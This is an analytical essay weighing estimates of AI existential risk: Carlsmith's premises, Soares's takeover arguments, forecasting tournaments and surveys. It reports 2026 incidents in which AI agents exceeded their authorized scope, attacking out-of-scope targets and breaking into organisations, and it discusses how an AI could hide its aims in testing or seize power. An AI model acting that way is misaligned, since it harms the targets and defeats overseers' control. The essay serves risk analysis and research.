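Twelve independent clues, each twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, would together give a likelihood ratio above 3,300. Someone who starts with an estimate of 4% needs only five such clues to reach 50%.

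A piece of evidence can multiply the odds of catastrophe by at most 1 divided by the probability of seeing that evidence when no catastrophe is coming. For example, if some alarming behaviour has a 20% chance of appearing anyway, observing it can multiply the odds by at most five.

The starting point also determines which evidence an analyst can still use. Freitas-Groff's classes assume that superhuman AI exists, so an analyst who starts from them can't count rapid progress towards such AI as evidence that it will kill people. Rapid progress does raise the probability that the AI will arrive before the deadline, but that probability is a separate factor and can't exceed 100%.

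Some forecasters would raise their estimates only modestly if AGI arrived. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its 2022 tournament, reports a follow-up survey of 78 superforecasters. Their median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they put the probability of extinction at 1%, though this question did not specify the cause. The increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, and they would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds.

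### Evidence that adds little

Suppose a model fails five different tests for deception. An analyst thinks each failure is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Multiplying the five ratios gives 3⁵ = 243, which raises her estimate from 1% to 71%. But if a single training fault caused all five failures, so that the first made the rest predictable, the combined ratio is only 3 and her estimate should be 2.9%. If each later failure still adds a little evidence, with a ratio of 1.2 given the earlier ones, the combined ratio is 6.2 and her estimate should be 5.9%.

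Evidence that both hypotheses predict has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however frightening it is. Suppose an AI system was 95% likely to break into some company's computers in 2026 if a catastrophe is coming, and 90% likely to do so if not. A break-in would have a ratio of 1.06 and barely change the estimate. A year with no break-ins would have probabilities of 5% and 10%, so it would halve the odds of catastrophe. Anyone who would lower their estimate after a year without break-ins should therefore raise it after a break-in, but only slightly if they expected one.

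### Carlsmith's chain of conditions

Most people who reach a high estimate argue from a model of how events would unfold, rather than by multiplying likelihood ratios. These arguments are either conjunctive, where several things must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, or disjunctive, where any one of several things would be enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Joe Carlsmith's work as an example of the first and Nate Soares's as an example of the second.

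*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems that people have lost control of will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith was then working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and in November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. Superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment later reviewed the report, and the table compares his figures with their medians from May 2023.

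| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes feasible to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
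| Some of this AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40% because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone uses the system. A system could hide its aims, but only if it had particular incentives to and nobody noticed. For the fourth premise, he expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. But he is pessimistic about international coordination, and he expects careless developers to put pressure on careful ones. The fourth premise's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. This premise fits some scenarios badly, because an AI that took power quietly or legally might do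 little damage in the process.

He describes the 5% as unstable. It ranges from about 1% to 40% depending on whether he uses low or high figures for each premise, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Going from 5% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Raising the first premise to 85%, and the third and fifth to 50%, would bring the total to about 10%.

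The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, with a product of 42% compared with his 21%. Their product for the last three was 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought people were more likely to build dangerous AI, but that it was far less likely to defeat humanity. They also disagreed with him about whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which is largely a moral question.

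The same news would therefore change the two estimates by very different amounts. If events confirmed the first three premises and left the probabilities of the others unchanged, Carlsmith's estimate would rise from 5% to 25%, while the superforecasters' figures would imply 0.5%. Even after a trillion dollars of damage, his figures would imply a 38% chance of catastrophe and theirs 2%. In practice, damage on that scale would probably change the superforecasters' views on the later premises too.

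### Whether multiplying stages biases the result

Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which a forecaster divides an event into many stages, is reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, and so gets a low probability for almost any event. If six stages should each be given 95%, their product is 74%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% would get at most 26%.

Soares (2021), who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and considers 5% much too low. He uses the shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith assigns the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, while Soares assigns them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Someone who started at 1% would need evidence with a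 likelihood ratio of about 330 to reach Soares's estimate.

Carlsmith had already discussed this possible bias, acknowledging that people may fail to fully imagine the earlier premises being true when judging later ones, and that adding premises tends to lower the total. Some catastrophes could also occur without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for those. But he points out that an argument with few premises can hide conditions that also have to be met, and that some events do require many things to happen. His total stayed at about 5% when he used three premises, and when he instead estimated the chance of avoiding catastrophe. He calls these checks only a start, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

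The superforecasters' answers are consistent with some downward bias. Their median estimate for all six premises being true was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This gap doesn't prove bias, because the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Another reviewer used all six premises and got 30%, so the format doesn't necessarily lead to a low estimate.

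The number of stages also cannot explain much of the gap between 5% and 77%, because both men used the same three premises. Soares himself says that a gap this large implies a disagreement about AI.

### Catastrophe as the default

Yudkowsky and Soares think survival would need a special explanation, rather than catastrophe. They argue this at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the main steps of the argument already appear in Soares's comments on Carlsmith's report.

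He first argues that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone mostly by thinking. It could design nanomachines built from proteins, obtain money online, and hire people it never meets to do the first physical steps. He expects this ability to arrive suddenly, because an AI that is 90% of the way to a working design cannot do 90% of the damage.

Soares next claims that people have a much harder task than the AI does. An AI that is indifferent to humanity could use any crude method that worked. To be safe, people would have to use AI to stop everyone else from building a destructive system, and then pass control to some process that could be trusted with the future. Soares thinks any AI able to plan something so difficult would itself be dangerous. He also thinks nobody is close to mastering its inner workings well enough to make it defer to people in everything.

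Most of his hope comes from the possibility that people have more time than he expects. He would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

In replies printed with the comments, Carlsmith answers that technologies usually improve in steps. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic came later. Partial success at nanotechnology might also be useful, so dangerous abilities could appear in weaker forms first. He finds it harder to describe a convincing takeover without nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking. Soares replies that any of these would be enough, and adds direct manipulation of human minds and unknown physics.

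The argument also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. Some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically, including Soares, who co-wrote one such theorem in 2015. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to these theorems. AI systems could still seek power even if the theorems fail, but a 95% probability for that step would be harder to justify.

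A persuasive argument is also evidence, and its weight depends on how often false alarms come with equally persuasive arguments. If one false alarm in 20 comes with such an argument, the argument can multiply the odds by at most 20. Carlsmith suspects that detailed visions of the future like his are generally wrong. He also says that the people he discusses AI risk with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

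### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, divides the ways humanity could survive AI into four. It models each as a barrier to catastrophe that matters only if the earlier ones have failed, and humanity survives if any one of them holds.

| Barrier | How it saves humanity | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | Nobody can work out how to build extremely powerful AI | Rapid progress so far, and AI that helps to improve AI |
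| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans it | Every developer gains by continuing while others stop |
| Alignment | Its goals give it no reason to destroy people | Competition for resources and for control |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks of failure add up over time |

They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its numbers collapse for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. AI that governed the world but left people free in their private lives would not count.

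To prevent a catastrophe, a technical plateau has to rule out more than superintelligence, because millions of human-level systems in charge of companies and weapons might be dangerous enough to cause one. Alignment requires only that an AI be indifferent to people, but indifference may not last. If such an AI left Earth to explore space, companies would go back to developing one they could use.

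The chance of destruction is the product of the four barriers' chances of failing. If each barrier has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It is 0.01% if each has a 90% chance of holding and 66% if each has a 10% chance, a 6,561-fold difference. For someone who gives each barrier a 5% to 25% chance of holding, Cappelen and colleagues report a range of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

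They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that optimists would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk. Their arithmetic doesn't support this. Giving each barrier a 53% chance of holding brings the total risk below 5%, and 69% brings it below 1%. A total above 50% would require strong evidence against all four barriers, because each would need less than about a 16% chance of holding, or some would need an even lower chance.

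The length of the period they consider, a few thousand years, also matters. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, the total chance of a fatal failure would be 95% over 3,000 years but only 7% by 2100. So the difficulty of controlling AI for millennia is a poor reason for a high estimate for this century. They say the challenges also apply to shorter periods, but they don't say how much weaker the challenges are over those periods.

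Cappelen and colleagues see an advantage in asking sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, rather than asking worried people to explain how it will die. This can expose sceptics' unexamined assumptions, but it is not evidence about AI. Someone with no idea about any of the steps might give each one 50%. The probability of catastrophe is then 1.6% if it requires six things to happen, as in Carlsmith's report, 6.25% if it requires four barriers to fail, and 94% if survival requires four things all to go right. A high estimate therefore needs evidence for the individual steps, which dividing up the question differently does not provide.

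### Observations that would move the estimate

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument into smaller claims, some of which researchers can test now. Four kinds of observation would be the most informative.

| Subject | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting without people | AI completes long projects, including physical ones, with no human help | Progress stalls while AI still needs people to correct its work |
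| Harmful aims | An unwanted aim returns after developers have trained the system to drop it | Developers can inspect a system's aims and confirm that a correction has lasted |
| Safeguards outside tests | Released systems get past limits that held in tests | Failures in public use stay rare as use grows |
| Defences | Intrusions go unnoticed, or developers carry on regardless | People quickly notice dangerous behaviour and stop it |

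AI systems have become much better at working alone. In December 2025, AISI still reported that self-replication skills were improving only in simplified settings. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as succeeding about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks completed successfully by OpenAI's agents.

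Hadshar reports that sceptical forecasters in the 2022 tournament had two main arguments. They doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and they thought the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely difficult. The 2026 results weaken the first argument but not the second. Hacking ability could help an AI take control of existing machines, but people would still have to maintain them. Most worried people expected these advances, so the results should not raise their estimates much either.

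Evidence about aims is harder to interpret. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). AISI had tested an earlier version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. That version completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

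Astra, the more capable system, completed forbidden attacks more often. It may be more willing to attack, or it may just be a better hacker, since an attack counts only if the system completes it. Also counting attempts would help to settle this. Neither result shows a lasting aim. A system that ignores limits to finish a task may have no plan beyond the task, though it could still do great harm. Stronger evidence would come from training the system to stop and then checking whether it resumes the attacks when it believes nobody is watching.

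OpenAI's decision to shelve the system supports one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism, since testing exposed a problem before release and the company had an incentive to act on it. People who are worried can reply that OpenAI built the system before it could control it, and that a less careful developer might have released it.

Several of the 2026 intrusions reached real organisations, so containment has already failed outside simulations, though released products may have different safeguards. Good test results are weak evidence of safety if a system can tell that it is being tested. If a safe system would pass 99% of the time and a deceptive one 95%, a pass lowers the odds of deception by only 4%. A failure raises them fivefold, though the developer may then fix the fault.

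The evidence on defences is mixed. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). Sceptics can argue that responses like this make a trillion-dollar disaster unlikely to end in disempowerment. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that accidents could lead to a ban on more powerful AI, although they note that earlier accidents have never restrained a technology for close to a thousand years.

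But a temporary pause by one company is much less than a ban. Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Events in 2026 lend some support to both sides of a disagreement in the 2022 tournament. Some forecasters thought that people would see the danger and refuse to give AI control of critical systems, while others expected them to hand over control because it would be much more efficient.

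None of these observations has a likelihood ratio close to those in the first table. Suppose a worried analyst and a sceptic both say that a failure like GPT-6.1's was 90% likely if a catastrophe is coming. The worried analyst thinks it was 45% likely otherwise, and the sceptic says 75%. Their likelihood ratios are 2 and 1.2, which would raise a 1% estimate to about 2% and 1.2%.

A likelihood ratio of 20 would require evidence that almost never occurs in a safe world. For example, three developers might each find that their systems had resumed the same hidden aim after training meant to remove it. An analyst would then raise her estimate from 1% to 17%, but only after checking that the three systems had not learned the aim from the same training data.

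## What forecasters and risk analysts conclude, and how good their record is

Other people's estimates can also be evidence, and are most useful when those people know something the analyst doesn't or have shown that they judge such questions well. In 2022, people who knew the technology and people with good forecasting records gave different estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

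The standard questions about catastrophe and extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and written reasons with teammates. Hadshar reports the median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
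| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are a historical baseline rather than anyone's current view.

Dividing each group's extinction figure for 2100 by its catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the specialists, so the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity in the first place. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters gave catastrophe a 4% chance and extinction a 0.074% chance, a ratio of only about 2%. Scott Alexander, writing about the tournament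 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that one reason for the difference is that an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but they could not wait until 2100 to find out who was right, and no one could be paid a prize after human extinction. For questions with deadlines after 2030, they therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave her own probability and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The closer her predictions were to their actual answers, the higher her score. If the experts' median was 3%, for example, someone who had predicted 2.5% would score higher than someone who had predicted 10%.

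People who do well at this also tend to forecast well over short periods, but nobody knows whether they also do so over decades. The top fifth of scorers in each group gave lower estimates than the rest. Among specialists, the top scorers' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all specialists. The top superforecasters' median was 0.088%.

This is weak evidence for the lower figures, partly because the top fifth of specialists was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

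In the follow-up survey, the specialists' median probability of extinction rose from 2% to 6% when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%. The assumption reduced the specialists' median from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain only a small part of the disagreement. With the deadline extended to 2200, the specialists gave 7% and the superforecasters 3%.

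### What the two sides argued

Several teams thought it would be extraordinarily hard to kill all but 5,000 people. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that about 10,000 people, twice that threshold, belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of the world. Another team saw no reason for an AI to track down people who pose no threat to it. Sceptics also expected the major military powers to fight back while the AI was still trying to take control of mines and chip factories.

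Forecasters who gave higher figures replied that an AI might kill people in remote places without looking for them. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Several AI systems might fight over resources and kill people in the process. These forecasters also thought that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has considered, and that one careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

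The argument about remote populations is good if an AI attacks only its rivals, but much weaker if the AI changes the atmosphere. Like the obstacles in the RAND study, the argument also has little bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

Few participants changed their minds, although there were prizes for persuading others. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise in the part of the tournament he saw. Another participant said in a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and that they had forgotten the details by then.

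The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Commenters on the announcement cite the tournament report's figures that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. They also cite its figures that about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the difference may come from a general sense of how fragile the world is.

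### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to four results that later occurred. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

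| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The numbers in the last column are likelihood ratios. Their product is about 65, which would be a strong reason to prefer the experts' view of AI progress if the four results were independent. But all four resulted from the same general improvement in language models, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to 3 or 4.

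The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a habit among specialists of expecting fast progress rather than better judgement.

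Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also be right about AI catastrophe every time until the first one happened.

The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one famous person's number. But this doesn't help an analyst choose between groups. The Institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero.

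### Sceptics and worried people

The 2023 adversarial collaboration avoided some of the tournament's problems by having 22 people discuss only AI for eight weeks. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

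The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

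The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A crux can have a small average effect on a forecaster's estimate even if one of its possible answers would change that estimate a lot. The Institute gives the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would more than triple her estimate to 3.4%, but a no, which is more likely, would only lower it to 0.4%. At least half the participants on each side had a question that was roughly this informative or more so.

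Both sides thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

The two groups disagreed partly because they started from different comparison cases. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group with the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The worried participants were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated in real systems. Incidents like those of 2026 are therefore more likely to change the sceptics' estimates, but those estimates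 started so low that even a large likelihood ratio would leave them far below 20%.

### Panels and surveys since

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel about catastrophic risk between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It compared each panelist's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI with their estimate of the risk from all causes. For the median expert, AI accounted for about 30% of the total risk if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid.

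On several questions, the superforecasters on this panel expect AI to progress faster or do more harm than the experts do. They gave a 70% chance of an AI disaster by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%. In an earlier survey of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. These results suggest that superforecasters as a group may no longer expect slower progress than experts. However, the panel and the tournament had different members, so the results don't prove that anyone changed their mind.

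The research project AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so the answers are about 18 months older than the panel's, although they were published later.

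The survey asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no deadline. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. About half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% after a fairly small shift in opinion.

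Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a probability below 10%, the share of researchers giving 10% or more would be about 5% instead of half. We have no reason to expect such an extreme difference, but the survey can't rule it out. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from.

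Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised an earlier round of the survey for how it framed its questions. The objection has some merit, since respondents who have never thought about extinction may take the question as a hint that the risk is substantial. But respondents were free to answer 0%, and the framing can't explain why the median rose between two rounds that asked the same question.

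### Why a good record says little about tiny probabilities

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance scores 0.001² = 0.000001, and one who gave it 1% scores 0.01² = 0.0001, a difference of 0.000099.

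If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.49 and a forecast of 40% gets 0.16, where lower is better. That difference of 0.33 is more than 3,000 times the difference between forecasting 1% and 0.1% for an event that doesn't happen. A forecaster could therefore overstate every 0.1% risk tenfold and still get a better overall score than others by predicting elections slightly better.

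Looking only at the rare events doesn't solve the problem, because there are too few of them. If the event in a given question doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.1% over 1% is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 330 independent questions without a single event, and nobody has a list of that many independent global catastrophes to forecast. The problem is much worse for smaller risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor calculated for events with a one-in-a-million chance.

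Alexander makes a similar point about the tournament. Humanity's survival over the 77 years to 2100 would be weak evidence for the sceptics' estimates, even if they are right. It would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the specialists' 3% by a ratio of only 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03. Even in the adversarial collaboration, it would favour 0.12% over 20% by a ratio of only 1.25.

He also found that when there was clear past data, such as how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, both groups used it and gave similar answers. Their answers diverged on events with no precedent, such as an AI catastrophe. A good record on questions with clear past data shows that someone can use a base rate, but not that they can choose one, which they would have to do for AI.

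People also find very small probabilities hard to express. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One commenter on the announcement suggested that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries.

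A Forecasting Research Institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament itself, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect far smaller than a millionfold would still matter. The specialists' median for extinction was only eight times the superforecasters', so even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups. Karger, who helped to run the tournament, told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events. Until they do, it makes sense to ask for each estimate in both forms and to show people familiar small risks, such as death by lightning, for comparison.

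The wording of a question also affects estimates of larger numbers. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the typical researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. A job consists of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain it.

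The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario. The average expert said 23%, and the Institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The difference matters to anyone combining the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress, because they need to weight each forecast by the probability of its scenario. The 23% isn't that probability, since an expert could be certain that progress will be ambiguous and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

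### The main positions

Toby Ord co-wrote the papers on natural extinction risk and on flawed arguments. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 10% from unaligned AI and about one in six from all causes. He counts the destruction of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. Hadshar also lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by the same deadline, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

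Some current and former staff of AI companies have given much higher figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a timeframe, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The same paper cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

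| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Figure | Method | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Median after team discussion | 2022 |
| AI specialists in the tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Median after team discussion | 2022 |
| Sceptics in the collaboration | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% | Median after eight weeks of debate | 2023 |
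| Worried participants in the collaboration | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% | Median after eight weeks of debate | 2023 |
| Experts on the standing panel | Catastrophe | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Survey median | May–June 2026 |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | Survey median | December 2024 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | Personal judgement | 2020 |
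| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% | Six premises, multiplied | 2021 and 2022 |
| Hubinger | Extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% | Personal judgement | September 2026 |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | About 50% | Personal judgement | 2026 |
| Vermeer and colleagues at RAND | Extinction | None | No figure | Study of three physical routes | 2025 |
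| Narayanan and Kapoor | Extinction | None | No figure | Criticism of the forecasts | 2024 |

10% appears several times in the table and means something different each time. Hubinger's 10% is by far the most alarming because it counts only extinction, and only within a decade. A 10% risk every decade would add up to about 54% by 2100. Ord's 10% covers a century and includes futures in which nobody dies.

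The estimates are also not independent, because many of these people have read the same books and discussed the question with one another. Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found its interviewees through its own contacts. According to the Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented and that the people who agreed to take part were mainly those with something to say.

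In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their typical answer was about 10%, the same as the researchers' median in the latest round. Kauk warns that these answers aren't independent judgements, since the models probably repeat published polls from their training data. It would clearly be a mistake to count them as 241 more estimates of 10%, and counting every worried researcher as a separate piece of evidence is a milder form of the same mistake.

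Some analysts decline to give a probability. Vermeer's team doubted that a figure would help policymakers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the available methods can't produce a reliable one. Others, such as Hinton, give a number but doubt that anyone can estimate the risk.

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said far too little is known to make an estimate.

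## A worked estimate from start to finish

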